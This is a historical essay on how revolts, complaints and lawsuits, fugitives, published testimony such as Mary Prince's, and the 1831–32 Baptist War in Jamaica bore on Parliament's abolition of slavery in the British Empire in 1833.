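Abolitionists could not use Smith's case for every revolt, and they also needed something to say about the rebels themselves. Matthews traces how their answer changed. After the Barbados revolt, they mainly denied that they had caused it, but this meant they had to offer another explanation. Wilberforce told the Commons in 1816 that enslaved people had risen under a weight "which they felt intolerable". He thus presented the rebels, whom planters had described as savages, as people with a grievance.

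After the Demerara rising, abolitionists compared the rebels to European workmen striking for better wages or shorter hours, and pointed to how few whites had died. British listeners knew about strikes, and Brougham himself had once defended 38 weavers in court after they tried to form a union. Abolitionists also began to use the killings and floggings of enslaved people as evidence against slavery. They demanded the colony's records, including the testimony of enslaved witnesses in their own dialect rather than a clerk's English. They used these records to argue that slavery would cause more revolts if Parliament left it alone.

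The comparison with a strike won sympathy, but it made the rebels' demands sound smaller than they were. Some asked only for free days, but the men who stopped Murray on the road told him they were tired of being slaves. Wilberforce had likewise blamed suffering for the revolt in Barbados, while the planters insisted that well-fed people had revolted because they expected to be free. The planters were defending their own conduct, but on this point they were probably closer to the truth. Elizabeth Heyrick, a campaigner from Leicester, was one of the few who defended the rebels without making them sound milder than they were. In *Immediate, not Gradual Abolition* (1824) she called revolt self-defence and attacked the movement's leaders for their politeness to planters.

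### What did not change

The rising frightened officials. The governor of Barbados warned London afterwards that "the ball has begun to roll" and nobody could say where it would stop. Such private alarm is what we would expect if the compulsion explanation were right. But ministers continued with the policy they had already adopted in May 1823, and imposed it first on Trinidad, which had not revolted. They did not free anyone or set a date for emancipation.

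The resolutions and the Trinidad order were still the basis of government policy in 1826, as Hansard shows. In 1832, nine years after the rising, ministers were still laying papers before Parliament on what they called the "melioration" of the enslaved population.

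## Complaints, lawsuits, flight and published testimony

Revolts were rare, and in the years between them thousands of enslaved people in the British colonies took complaints to officials. They said an overseer had flogged them beyond the legal limit, made them work on their free day or kept them short of food. Few asked for freedom, since the officials usually had no power to grant it. But some of the paperwork reached London, where ministers and abolitionists read it.

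### Where people could complain

In Jamaica people complained to a magistrate, who was usually a planter. From 1787 magistrates and parish vestrymen could also sit as a "council of protection" to investigate mutilation, and later laws let them hear other kinds of ill-treatment. Each parish assembled a new council for every case, and nobody kept a central record. The British government repeatedly urged Jamaica to give the job to a single official, but the colony resisted (Becker 2021, *The Rule of the Lash and the Rule of Law*).

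Berbice, a former Dutch colony next to Demerara, had a public prosecutor called the fiscal, who also heard complaints from enslaved people. Burnard, in *Hearing Slaves Speak*, draws on ninety-two cases from the fiscal's records, some of them brought by people who had walked long distances. He warns that officials made these records for their own purposes, but he finds them a good guide to what enslaved people thought their owners owed them.

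The strongest office was that of protector of slaves, which ministers first created for Trinidad. In 1830 an order in council set common rules for protectors there and in Demerara, Berbice, St Lucia, the Cape of Good Hope and Mauritius. According to Hansard, a protector could not own slaves or act as a magistrate in their cases. He had to keep records at a public office, look into any injury he heard of, and sue or prosecute if he thought it right.

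### Catherine White and Ann King

In January 1831 a planter's young daughter in Port Royal parish, Jamaica, told Ann King, a twenty-year-old enslaved servant (Becker also calls her Amelia), to feed the dog a second time. King refused, and the girl's mother, Mrs Jackson, beat her with a stick. King's mother, Catherine White, begged Mrs Jackson to use a whip instead, because she thought it would do less damage. The Jacksons then made King stand by the door all day without food. White kept protesting, so they put her in the stocks. For six weeks she spent her nights there and picked coffee by day.

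King slipped out one night and set off for the neighbouring parish of Kingston. Her owner, John Rawleigh Jackson, was the custos, or chief magistrate, of Port Royal, and she later testified that "master said he was over all the magistrates". Jackson's brother Campbell, another magistrate, caught her on the way. The family put her to field work and kept her in the stocks at night, and sometimes for a week at a stretch.

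The two women got their complaint to a magistrate named Archibald Palmer, perhaps while he was making his rounds. Palmer did not oppose slavery, but he saw the conflict of interest and asked the governor, Lord Belmore, to let another parish investigate. Campbell Jackson acted first, calling a council of protection in Port Royal. He had the women locked in the workhouse for their "protection" and threatened them with violence until they told him their story. The council ruled that the complaint was frivolous, since the law set no limit on how long an owner could confine someone if he gave a reason. Palmer refused to vote, and only one magistrate dissented.

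Belmore then had the attorney general bring charges in a higher court. The grand jury inspected the women's injuries but did not let them speak, and it refused to indict. Belmore had run out of legal options, so he suspended Jackson from his posts. He later dismissed both brothers for good, with the Colonial Office's encouragement. The House of Commons published the correspondence in 1832, and the *Anti-Slavery Reporter*, the abolitionists' periodical, printed details of the case.

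The case came at a bad time for the West India interest, which was telling the British public that colonial courts could restrain cruel owners, but in Port Royal the accused owner was the chief magistrate. White and King gained nothing from his disgrace. The authorities sent them back to the Jacksons, and no later record of them survives. Becker suspects that the family treated them even worse after losing its position.

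### What complaining cost

From 1817, Jamaican law let a council of protection punish people whose complaints it judged groundless. In May 1825, eight workers from Galloway plantation accused their overseer, Charles Kirkland, of overworking them and punishing them excessively. The record gives no further details of their complaint. The magistrates decided that Kirkland had shown "great moderation and forbearance" and sentenced each of the eight to fifteen lashes and several days in the workhouse. Three of them got another week of hard labour and twenty-five more lashes.

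Witnesses also risked punishment. Robert Livingston testified that a white man had ordered four gallons of dirty water poured through a handkerchief into a woman's mouth. Livingston's owner, who also owned the woman, charged him with perjury, arguing that nobody could drink that much. In January 1831 a court sentenced Livingston to six months in the workhouse.

Fear of reprisals also distorted the evidence. In 1826 eight white men asked a court to find out whether John Jacob Stamp had cut off an ear of Robert Baugh, whom he owned. Baugh told the court that he was happy and his master was kind, and the court closed the case without recording whether he was missing an ear.

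Even enslaved people whose complaints succeeded usually returned to the person they had accused, because Jamaican courts could free someone only in cases of extreme mutilation. The court fined one overseer £20 for having an iron collar put on a girl named Abba.

Becker suggests that some people kept complaining under these conditions because they hoped a public hearing would shame an overseer into behaving better. Complainants often came in groups and chose their grievances with care. In 1823 more than twenty people from Lou Layton estate complained about their overseer, and many stressed that Bessy Chambers, who was pregnant, had been flogged until she miscarried. Planters were worried about falling numbers of enslaved workers, so they might take a miscarriage seriously. History Workshop's *Whose House and Whose Tools* finds that people similarly tailored their complaints to the crown's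 protectors. People who complained only about excessive cruelty would therefore not necessarily have accepted a milder form of slavery.

### How a complaint reached someone who could act

In 1780 the enslaved driver Caesar got a letter past his overseer to Scotland, but it went to his owner. The Galloway workers reached magistrates whose job was to hear them, but left too little on paper for anyone in London to use. White and King's complaint would probably have failed too if Palmer had not bypassed his colleagues and written to the governor.

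Testimony could have an effect only if someone was obliged to record it, it could be sent past the local rulers, and it reached readers who had power and little to lose from the end of slavery. The protectors met the first two conditions far better than Jamaica's magistrates did. Abolitionists found such readers in Parliament and among the voters.

In May 1830, as Hansard records, Buxton got the Commons to order the papers on George Wilson Bridges, a Jamaican clergyman. Bridges had brutally whipped an enslaved woman named Kitty Hylton because he disliked the dinner she had prepared. A London pamphlet from about the same time, *State of law and manners in Jamaica*, printed the evidence from the case.

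Discovering Bristol's *Election address* describes how Eleanor Mead, another enslaved woman in Jamaica, received 58 lashes on the orders of her owner, a Mrs Earnshaw, when the legal limit was 39. One of Mead's children had to help hold her down. Mead escaped that night and complained to a magistrate, but only enslaved people had seen how many lashes she received, and their word was not enough. Earnshaw went unpunished and got Mead back. The *Anti-Slavery Reporter* published the story, and supporters of Edward Protheroe, the antislavery candidate in Bristol, reprinted it for the election of 1830. Bristol had grown rich on slavery, and Protheroe lost to a West India merchant. He won a seat there the following year, though by then the main issue was parliamentary reform.

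### Did litigation help to end slavery?

The historian Mishler makes the boldest case for the importance of these complaints in *Improper and Almost Rebellious Conduct*. He argues that new laws after 1807 encouraged enslaved people to claim protection from violence, enough food, and the right to keep their families together. They enforced these rights by taking owners and overseers before magistrates, and by the 1820s they were doing so publicly and in groups. This forced owners to answer to the state for how they treated people they regarded as private property, and it strengthened the claim that enslaved people were subjects of the king.

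Mishler uses the case files to link the litigation to London. According to *Improper and Almost Rebellious Conduct*, the Colonial Office cited them when it criticised colonial slave laws, and abolitionists used them to press for immediate emancipation. For example, the Anti-Slavery Society's *Anti-Slavery Monthly Reporter, March 1829* carried an article on "Fresh Atrocities in Berbice". Mishler calls the litigation "operationally antislavery", meaning that it weakened slavery even when the complainants asked for much less than freedom. He concludes that it pushed Parliament to pass the act of 1833.

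The files certainly reached London and people there used them, but it is harder to show that they changed Parliament's decision. Complaints had been arriving for years before Parliament acted, so they do not easily explain why it acted in 1833. Mishler's argument would be weaker if ministers' private papers from 1832 and 1833 discussed revolt and elections at length but rarely mentioned the complaints. It would also be weaker if owners facing many complaints kept as much control over their workers as owners facing few.

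Litigation could also have helped slavery survive. Whenever a court fined an overseer, planters could say that the law worked. Becker similarly argues that the abolitionists' focus on extreme cruelty let slaveholders reply that better laws would stop it.

Mishler's argument works better as an explanation of what the act contained. During apprenticeship, the power to punish workers passed from their former owners to special magistrates. Ministers would have had good reason to want this after reading how planters judged complaints against one another. Williams (2022) similarly argues in *Anticipating Freedom* that open and covert resistance in Barbados influenced Parliament's decision to put a transitional stage before full freedom. If so, resistance did not always push Parliament towards a more generous law.

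Millett, in *Law, Lineage, Gender, and the Lives of Enslaved Indigenous People*, describes how more than ninety enslaved people in Belize, a British settlement in Central America, claimed freedom in 1821 on the grounds that they had Indigenous ancestors. Their owners fought them for five years. The claim failed in law in 1826, but the claimants were freed because official attitudes to slavery had changed. Dutt (2023) sees an "Indian" slaves case of 1822 and a wave of escapes in 1825 as part of a shift of authority over slavery from settlers in Belize to London.

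### Fugitives who crossed between empires

In May 1819 four men named George, Ferdinand, Alexander and Laurent escaped by canoe from French Guadeloupe to Dominica, a nearby British island. Caribbean governments had often returned one another's runaways. But Dominica's governor, Charles Maxwell, thought Britain's ban on the slave trade might apply to these men, and handed them to a customs officer, Symonds Bridgwater. Jansen (2025) follows the legal trouble that resulted in *A Sanctuary to Crime*.

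The two officials had a financial motive. When the navy seized an illegal slave ship, a court could confiscate the captives and turn them over to the Crown as soldiers or bound labourers, and the officers responsible received a bounty for each person. Maxwell and Bridgwater tried to treat fugitives the same way and claimed £10 to £13 for each. In November 1821 a judge in Dominica, who owned a plantation himself, ruled for the French owners of five fugitives, saying that Parliament had never meant to welcome "voluntary Self Importers".

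The government's lawyers advised in 1819, and again in 1822, that the rules for captives from slave ships did not cover fugitives. But the law banned anyone from shipping a person out of a British colony as a slave, apart from certain listed exceptions, and Parliament had not listed fugitives from foreign colonies. Officials therefore could not send them back and had to treat them as free. The colonial secretary, Lord Bathurst, kept the first opinion secret. In 1825 he told all the governors about the rule and advised them to expel fugitives as unwanted foreigners, but not to return them to their owners.

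News of this protection spread among enslaved people too. Margaret Moodley escaped from Dutch St Eustatius to British St Kitts, where a man kidnapped her and took her back into slavery. In October 1829 she appealed to Robert Claxton, a customs officer on Tortola in the British Virgin Islands, after people from Tortola recommended him. She told him that the governor's secretary had said English law protected her in a British colony.

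One estimate put the number of French fugitives in Dominica at about 400 by early 1833. The Colonial Office worried that they would teach enslaved people in the British islands that running away was worthwhile, but it could not get Parliament to close the loophole. It drafted a bill in 1823 and dropped it after talks with legislators, including the abolitionist Stephen Lushington. Planters tried again in 1828 with the colonial secretary's support and failed.

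The fugitives had created the problem by escaping, and opposition in Parliament kept officials from solving it in a way that harmed the fugitives. The joint explanation fits only what happened to these people. Jansen accepts that the panic over them was not a major cause of abolition. Their safety was not assured either. In 1828 British officials quietly gave at least fifty people back to the French in an exchange of runaways, and British owners could still reclaim people who had escaped abroad.

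### Mary Prince

Mary Prince could tell her story directly in London, without relying on a colonial official to pass it on. She was born into slavery in Bermuda in about 1788 and worked in the salt ponds of the Turks Islands before John Adams Wood bought her and took her to Antigua. There she married a free man, Daniel James, without Wood's permission. Wood and his wife brought her to England in 1828. After several quarrels, she left their house and asked the Anti-Slavery Society for help.

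In England, Wood could not force her to go back with him. But a court had ruled in 1827 that a person who returned to the colonies from England became a slave again, so she could not rejoin her husband and stay free. Wood refused to sell her freedom. The Society unsuccessfully petitioned Parliament on her behalf in 1829. She became a servant in the home of the Society's secretary, Thomas Pringle.

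According to Pringle, it was Prince's idea to publish her life. Unlike Olaudah Equiano, who wrote his own book, Prince dictated hers to Susanna Strickland, a writer staying with the Pringles. Pringle questioned Prince about the details, cut repetitions and corrected the grammar, but said he kept her wording as far as he could. *The History of Mary Prince* came out in 1831 and went through three editions that year. In it she says, "I have felt what a slave feels, and I know what a slave knows". Strickland also took down the life of Ashton Warner, a man from St Vincent who died before it was published. The proceeds of his book, which Documenting the American South reproduces, were meant to help his mother and, if there was enough money, to free his wife and child.

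Pringle expected readers to want more than Prince's word, so he included a long supplement with letters about her character and a reply to Wood's accusations. A later edition added a letter in which Strickland and three other women, including Pringle's wife, described the scars on Prince's back. Prince also had to appear respectable. She had told Strickland about a relationship with a white captain before her marriage, but the book left it out.

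James MacQueen, a journalist who defended the planters, attacked Prince's morals and Pringle's honesty in *Blackwood's Magazine*. Pringle sued the magazine's London publisher for libel and won £5 in February 1833. Wood then sued Pringle over the book. Pringle could not bring witnesses from the West Indies to prove its claims, and Wood won £25. Prince testified in both cases. In the second, she spoke about the captain and said she had told Strickland everything.

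The verdict for Wood did not establish that Prince had lied, since Pringle had to prove events thousands of miles away, mostly seen by people he could not call as witnesses. But the omission had given Wood's side a way to attack her. Her editors doubted that readers who were willing to believe a pious, married woman had suffered terribly would also believe a woman with a more complicated past.

Antigua freed its enslaved people on 1 August 1834 without apprenticeship, so Prince could then have gone home to her husband as a free woman, but nobody knows whether she did.

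## Jamaica's Baptist War of 1831–32 and the parliamentary inquiries

The largest revolt in the British Caribbean began in western Jamaica on 27 December 1831. Up to 60,000 of the island's roughly 300,000 enslaved people took part. Soldiers and militia suppressed the revolt within about two weeks, and the authorities executed more than 300 people in the months that followed. Whites blamed Baptist missionaries, so the revolt became known as the Baptist War. By the following summer, both houses of Parliament were holding inquiries into slavery, and the Commons inquiry was examining how to end it.

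### Waiting for the free paper

The campaign in Britain had become bolder before the revolt. In April 1831 Buxton asked the Commons to find the best means of abolishing slavery throughout the empire. Hansard records that he based his motion on how enslaved people generally lived rather than on particular cases of cruelty.

The Colonial Office, then under Lord Goderich, expected this to cause trouble in the colonies. *The Jamaica Slave Rebellion of 1831* (1968) describes how the office sent the West Indian governors a royal proclamation in June to use if enslaved people grew restless. Jamaica's governor, Lord Belmore, did not issue it until 22 December. Demerara's governor had made much the same mistake in 1823.

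The planters helped to spread the news. From July to November they held public meetings against abolition across the island. Speakers called for armed resistance and discussed getting help from the United States, and the newspapers printed what they said. Belmore thought the meetings seemed calculated "to disturb the minds of the slaves", but he let them go ahead. In November the Assembly refused, almost unanimously, even to discuss a ban on flogging women.

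Few enslaved people could follow events in London exactly, but rumours spread. One was that the whites in the Assembly planned to shoot the men and keep the women and children in slavery. William Knibb, a Baptist missionary at Falmouth on the north coast, heard from members of his church that overseers taunted people while flogging them, saying that their victims would soon be free and that they meant to get it out of them first. Knibb wrote in July that people were waiting for King William to send "their free paper".

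It had also been a bad year. A six-month drought and then heavy rain damaged the food crops, and smallpox and dysentery spread. Ward notes that economic explanations of the revolt stress the widening gap between deaths and births. Lord Howick, the under-secretary for the colonies, later gave the Commons figures for this, which appear in Hansard's *Slavery in the Colonies*. Jamaica's enslaved population had been shrinking by about four in every thousand a year, and then by seven and a half. (This Howick was the son of the man who had argued for the ban on the slave trade in 1807, and who was now prime minister as Earl Grey.)

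### Sharpe's plan

Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved domestic worker in Montego Bay, could read and closely followed the British campaign against slavery. The Baptist mission there had put him in charge of a class of converts. He was also a "daddy", or leader, among the native Baptists, whose congregations enslaved people ran themselves and which mixed Christianity with African religion. Planters allowed enslaved people no organised activity except religious meetings, so Sharpe, as a leader in both kinds of church, could reach an unusual number of people.

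From about August, Sharpe and his helpers recruited at prayer meetings. Afterwards they asked a few people to stay behind, explained the plan and urged them to swear on the Bible not to work after Christmas. They often quoted the text "No man can serve two masters". By December they had followers in St James and five other western parishes, across about 600 square miles.

It is less clear what people had agreed to do. In prison Sharpe told Henry Bleby, a Wesleyan missionary, that he had planned a strike. After the holidays, when the sugar harvest was due to start, people were to sit down and refuse to work until their owners acknowledged that they were free and agreed to pay them wages. Sharpe expected the whites to shoot some of them as an example, and wanted the rest to carry on without fighting back.

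But two of Sharpe's aides, Robert Gardner and Thomas Dove, took military titles and led a regiment during the revolt. They confessed that he had planned an armed rising, and that he chose Christmas because the whites would be away in the towns and people could easily collect weapons from the estates. *The Jamaica Slave Rebellion of 1831* suggests that most people were supposed to strike while a smaller number fought in support. This would reconcile the two accounts, though all three men had reasons not to tell the whole truth, since Sharpe was talking to a minister who preached peace and his aides were confessing to people who could hang them.

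Sharpe was too well informed to think that the king had already freed anyone. Some of his followers nevertheless heard that he had said a law freeing them had passed in March. If he did say so, he was deliberately using the kind of rumour that had helped start the revolts in Barbados and Demerara. Others expected Thomas Burchell, the Baptist minister at Montego Bay, to bring the free paper when he returned from England at Christmas.

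The missionaries learned of the plan only when they met their congregations over the holiday. On 27 December Knibb told a crowd at the opening of a new chapel that the story of their freedom was "false as Hell can make it", and begged them to go back to work. His listeners were furious and accused their ministers of deserting them.

### The fires and the reprisals

That evening rebels set fire to the great house and sugar works at Kensington, an estate in the hills above Montego Bay, and a peaceful strike was no longer possible. According to a letter quoted in The Gazette's *This month in history*, people at the town's courthouse had seen six fires since sunset. *Slave rebellions in the Caribbean hasten the end of slavery* (Gott, 2020) reports that George Blyth, a Presbyterian missionary, counted sixteen from his house the next day.

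The rebels had also lost any chance of surprise. The week before Christmas, a labour dispute on an estate near Montego Bay had led the magistrates to call for troops, and Belmore had sent warships. BlackPast's *The Baptist War (1831-1832)* reports that about 150 rebels attacked a militia regiment in the far west of the island and lost about 25 men, while the militia lost one. Most of the fighting was over by the first week of January, though small groups held out in the mountains for another two months.

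Most accounts say that up to 60,000 people took part, but King's Collections' *Uprising in Jamaica* gives 50,000. Both figures probably include many people who only stopped work. *Dissenting Missionaries, Public Opinion and the Campaign Against British Colonial Slavery, 1831-1834* (Haigh, 2019) counts 14 whites and more than 200 enslaved people killed. BlackPast also reports 14 dead besides the rebels, but describes them as free black people who supported the revolt, so one of the two accounts probably misidentifies them.

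COVE's *The Baptist War* reports 207 rebels killed in the revolt and another 310 to 340 deaths afterwards. The Gazette puts executions alone at over 300 and adds that the authorities displayed many of the heads around the plantations. Haigh's figure of 400 covers people executed or flogged, so it can't be compared with the others.

Haigh puts the damage to property at about £1 million, ten times the figure for Tacky's Revolt in 1760. Making Freedom's *Jamaica Rebellion* gives over £1 million as the value of the estates that the rebels damaged, not of the damage itself. Either way, the rebels burned a great deal and killed few people for their numbers.

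### The attack on the missionaries

The Baptists had 24 chapels and some 10,000 members in Jamaica by 1831. Whites were sure that the missionaries had planned the revolt, as whites in Demerara had been about John Smith. Under martial law, the authorities ordered the missionaries to join the militia. Knibb and two colleagues thought that ministers were exempt and ignored the order, so soldiers arrested them and took them to Montego Bay by canoe in the heat of the day. The *Jamaica Courant*, a newspaper, called shooting "too honourable a death" for such men.

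Burchell came back from England in early January, and the navy held him on a frigate for a month while officials searched his papers and found nothing incriminating. Magistrates then detained him and another Baptist on a claim that Burchell had told his congregation to fight and pray for freedom. Nobody could support the claim, and Burchell left for New York in March. The attorney-general dropped the case against Knibb too. Knibb pointed out that the courts had convicted only three of the thousand members of his own congregation, and that many others had defended their masters' property.

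White mobs meanwhile attacked the chapels. Buxton told the Commons that they had destroyed fourteen in Jamaica while several magistrates looked on, and offered to name three of them. George Wilson Bridges, the clergyman who had whipped Kitty Hylton, preached that the missionaries had caused the revolt. He helped found the Colonial Church Union, which set out to drive the missionaries from the island. Haigh dates the Union's first meeting to July 1832, but Buxton was already describing the Union in May. Its campaign led to the tarring of a Wesleyan missionary and an attack on a Baptist's home. Free black people objected so strongly that whites began to fear a civil war.

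The missionaries complained to the governor and decided to send men to London. The Baptists chose Knibb, and the Wesleyans chose Peter Duncan and John Barry. The planters had wanted to silence the missionaries, but they gave three white ministers who had lived among enslaved people for years a reason to go to Britain and talk about slavery.

### Knibb and the evangelical public

News of the revolt reached London in mid-February 1832, and Haigh has traced how the British press handled it. On 21 February the *Morning Chronicle* printed letters from colonists who blamed abolitionist politicians and, in some cases, the missionaries. The *Liverpool Mercury* replied that the missionaries had no motive to start a revolt and would have known that they would die for it. The *Newcastle Courant* remarked that missionaries' zeal too often exceeded their discretion. A local reader, John Fenwick, wrote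 in to say that nobody had ever produced "even the shadow of proof" against a missionary in any West Indian revolt. He and several editors brought up the case of John Smith.

Knibb had hated slavery since his first months in Jamaica, but the Baptist Missionary Society expected its missionaries to stay out of politics. The planters' response to the revolt persuaded him to speak out. When he reached England in June, he told the Society that he would speak publicly whatever the consequences for him. For the next two years he toured Britain calling for an immediate end to slavery.

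The Anti-Slavery Society could already organise such a campaign because in the summer of 1831, months before the revolt, it had set up an Agency Committee to send lecturers around the country. The West India interest had its own speakers, and on 15 December 1832 one of them, Peter Borthwick, debated with Knibb in the Assembly Rooms at Bath. A shorthand writer took down their argument over whether the Baptists had incited the revolt. The transcript went through at least two editions as Knibb and Borthwick's *Colonial Slavery*, at eightpence a copy. The pamphlet also advertised the evidence of the Commons committee on slavery, priced at eight shillings.

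Haigh concludes that news of the persecution and the missionaries' own speeches did much to bring evangelicals into the last stage of the campaign. He shows clearly how angry the religious press and its readers were. It is harder to know how much the news and speeches added, because evangelicals were already active. The Wesleyans' annual conference had called for antislavery petitions in 1830, and petitioning rose that year, well before anyone attacked a chapel in Jamaica. The persecution probably made committed people more determined, and it gave less committed ones a grievance of their own.

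The petitioners who complained about Smith's treatment in 1824 had expressly left slavery out of their complaint, but Knibb asked the same kind of audience to abolish it. His argument was easy to accept because the planters had made plain that they would not tolerate chapels for enslaved people. Buxton saw the advantage at once. He told the Commons that he was sorry for the missionaries but glad that the colonists had shown the people of England what they were like.

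### Two committees

The West India interest asked for the first inquiry. On 17 April 1832 Lord Harewood presented a petition to the Lords from planters and merchants who wanted a committee on their affairs. According to Hansard, he said the City of London had never seen a larger or more respectable meeting of West India proprietors. The Lords asked their committee to examine how enslaved people lived, what the colonies had done to improve their condition, and why the colonies were in distress, but did not ask it how to end slavery.

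In May, one peer complained that a proprietor had moved for this committee, and that proprietors filled much of it, chose the witnesses and asked most of the questions. According to Hansard, he asked what the public would think of people judging their own cause. The witnesses included the Duke of Manchester, who had governed Jamaica for many years.

On 24 May Buxton asked the Commons for a committee of its own, to find ways of ending slavery as soon as was safe for everyone in the colonies. Lord Althorp, who led for the government, agreed to the committee but wanted to tie it to Canning's cautious resolutions of 1823. Buxton refused and said he would force a vote even if he stood alone. Ninety members voted with him. The government won, but the Commons now had a committee on the "extinction" of slavery.

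Parliament set up this committee in reaction to the revolt itself, the attacks on the chapels, and an antislavery campaign that was already under way when both happened. Some popular accounts present it as a response to Sharpe's death, since it began its work about a week later. But the authorities hanged Sharpe in Montego Bay on 23 May, the day before Buxton's motion, and London could hardly have heard of the execution before July, because the first news of the revolt had taken about seven weeks to cross the Atlantic. Knibb had not yet landed, so the committee was not a response to him either.

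The committee organised its inquiry around the propositions that enslaved people would work and support themselves once free, and that withholding freedom was more likely to cause an upheaval than granting it. It therefore asked witnesses to compare the danger of continuing slavery with the danger of ending it, whereas planters had usually talked only about the latter. The committee ran out of time, and in August it published the evidence without recommending a plan.

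The first witnesses included William Taylor, who had managed estates in Jamaica and spoke against slavery, and the missionaries Barry and Duncan. Knibb also testified. On the other side, William Shand told the Select Committee on the Extinction of Slavery that he had once been in charge of 18,000 to 20,000 enslaved people. He had gone to Jamaica in 1791 and left for the last time in 1826, so he knew the plantations well but was not there in the years leading up to the revolt.

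Neither committee called anyone who was then enslaved in the colonies. They also did not call Mary Prince, who was in London, had published her life story the year before, and could have told them what slavery was like. The rebels' own words did reach Parliament in a report by Jamaica's Assembly, which consisted largely of statements that Anglican clergymen had taken down from prisoners awaiting trial or execution. The report did not include Sharpe's account of a peaceful strike, which might have helped the rebels' case most. Bleby published that account in 1853.

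### Fear and justice in the debate of 24 May

Buxton spent most of his speech on justice. He said that the enslaved population had fallen by 52,000 in eleven years, in a good climate and without war or famine. He also estimated how many lashes overseers gave each year, using official returns from Demerara that showed about 200,000 for 69,000 enslaved people. At the same rate, the 755,000 enslaved people in all the slave colonies would receive 2.2 million. The method was rough, but he thought the total too low, because Jamaica kept no such records and still allowed the flogging of women.

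Near the end, he turned to the fear that he said weighed on him most heavily. He warned that a crisis was coming in which Britain would have to free enslaved people at once or watch them try to take their freedom by force, and that it would be worse if Britain were at war with France by then. According to Hansard, he asked Althorp what the government would do in a general insurrection. He doubted that the public would pay for a war against people fighting for their rights, and said that in such a war "the heart of the people of England would lean toward the enemy".

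Buxton's speech presents the joint explanation as a threat. He warned ministers that they might be unable to suppress the next revolt because voters would object to the killing. He may well have exaggerated, since the army had just put down a huge revolt and the public had complained far more about the chapels than about the executions. Matthews argues that abolitionists gradually adopted the planters' warnings about revolt but drew the opposite lesson from them, and this speech is a good example.

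The same revolt made other members more cautious. Sir Robert Peel, a leading opponent of the government, pointed out that the insurrection was "scarcely yet suppressed". He feared that a vote against slavery with no plan attached would raise false hopes, and that the government would then have to shoot the people it had misled, which he thought a greater injustice than slavery itself. He compared Buxton's motion to the French decree of 1794, which had also abolished slavery first and left the details to a committee. Sir Charles Wetherell said that a declaration for unqualified emancipation would be "the signal for revolt". Another member, Gally Knight, cited Saint-Domingue as a warning both to planters who resisted too long and to abolitionists who moved too fast.

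Members had drawn opposite conclusions from Saint-Domingue in 1792 and 1807 too, but now hardly anyone wanted slavery to last. Peel said that he had never objected to ending it. Sir George Murray, the former colonial secretary, said that nothing could be more desirable than abolition, provided the government went about it carefully. A week later the Duke of Buckingham, whose son had presented the planters' petition to the Commons, urged ministers to settle the matter themselves and end the suspense. According to Hansard, he thought that few people could wish slavery to continue very long.

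The revolt was only partly responsible for this. Buxton read out a protest that planters in the crown colonies had sent to Goderich in October 1831, two months before the revolt. They objected to the government's new rules for amelioration and asked it to stop using "indirect and doubtful methods", free enslaved people at once and decide what compensation was fair. These planters were probably bargaining, since they were losing money and compensation would have helped. Even so, some owners were ready to discuss terms before the revolt began.

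### What officials said among themselves

Howick said little about revolt in his speech that day. He argued that amelioration saved lives, citing figures from St Lucia, where births had begun to exceed deaths under the new rules. He blamed the present difficulties on Peel and his colleagues, who had avoided a settlement in 1823, when tempers were cooler.

In private, Howick and Henry Taylor, the clerk who ran the Colonial Office's West Indian business, worried a great deal about violence, often the violence that might follow emancipation. In 1826 Taylor had cited the massacres in Saint-Domingue as a reason to free people gradually. He later objected, in writing to Howick, that if planters lost their right to own people, freed people might see no reason to respect their right to own land, and might fight for the land too.

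Both men also expected freed people to leave the sugar plantations if they could. Howick wanted vagrancy laws and a land tax to keep them there. At the end of 1832, Taylor wrote an 85-page paper proposing that public money buy each enslaved person's freedom for two days a week, and that the person then earn enough to buy the rest. He soon gave the scheme up. He later thought its worst fault was political, because such a complicated plan would not have satisfied the abolitionists or the public at that late stage. He also mentioned "louder alarms" as a possible reason for dropping it, but did not say what they were.

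Goderich put proposals for abolition before the cabinet in December 1832. The clearest sign that he feared a revolt is the proclamation his office sent out in June 1831, but at that point he tried to calm people rather than free them. Howick later came closer to Buxton's view. In October 1833, after Parliament had passed a more limited measure than he wanted, he wrote privately that if trouble followed, it would be because the freedom was incomplete.

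Taylor's memoirs give the revolt a larger role than these papers do. He recalled that the protectors of slaves sent in reports, and that the Colonial Office drew attention to each atrocity in its replies, then laid the papers before Parliament so that the *Anti-Slavery Reporter* could print them. In his account, public anger grew, and rumours of it reached the enslaved, who rose in 1831. The revolt failed, he wrote, but indirectly it was "a death-blow to slavery". He added that the reform of Parliament might have been enough without it. Taylor was close to the decisions, but he was writing decades later and gave his own office a flattering part. He also wrongly thought that no whites had died.

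Edward Stanley, who succeeded Goderich as colonial secretary, described the pressure on the government differently when he introduced its plan on 14 May 1833. He spoke of planters deep in financial difficulty and of a public determined to end slavery. According to Hansard, he said that this determination was harder to resist because it rested on "sincere religious feelings", and that no minister could dare disregard it. Stanley was describing compulsion as well as conscience, but in this passage the compulsion came from British voters. Caution about mentioning revolt does not fully explain this emphasis, since Buxton and Peel had openly discussed the danger of revolt in the same chamber a year earlier.

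## What moved the votes of 1833

Parliament passed the abolition act in August 1833, three and a half months after Stanley introduced the government's plan. Nobody forced a vote on the second reading, the stage at which the Commons decides whether to accept the principle of a bill. The contested votes were on how much to pay the owners and how long freed people should have to keep working for them. Those votes are now the best numerical evidence on what turned Parliament against slavery, though they fit poorly with the view that owners pressed for abolition.

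### A new House of Commons

The Reform Act of 1832 abolished many small boroughs that wealthy patrons had controlled, and gave seats to industrial towns that had none. But the total number of voters rose only a little, and about a third of the surviving constituencies lost voters (Leon-Ablan 2024, *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire*).

The first election under the new rules ran from December 1832 to January 1833. Campaigners asked candidates to promise to vote for abolition, and an antislavery paper, *The Tourist*, printed the names of those who did. Figueroa and Fouka (2023), in *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, count at least 130 elected members who had pledged. Some candidates made the promise without believing in it. William Cobbett, a radical journalist, had long complained that abolitionists ignored the English poor, but he pledged when he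 stood in Manchester, where abolition was popular.

Petitions kept up the pressure after the election. In 1833, about one in five British men over fifteen signed a petition against slavery. Many of them had no vote even after reform, so petitioning was their main way of reaching Parliament.

### Paying the owners

Buxton had accepted since 1823 that slave owners would get some compensation. Parliament compensated landowners when it took their land, and slave owners argued that the same rule covered enslaved people. The Anti-Slavery Society itself estimated in 1825 that compensation would cost about £33.6 million. Compensation was also practical, because colonial officials would have to carry out the law and well-compensated planters were less likely to take Jamaica out of the empire.

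Stanley first offered slave owners a loan of £15 million. Under pressure from the West India interest, this became a grant of £20 million, about 5 per cent of Britain's annual output, while the freed people received nothing. According to Figueroa and Fouka, Britain finished paying off the resulting debt only in 2015.

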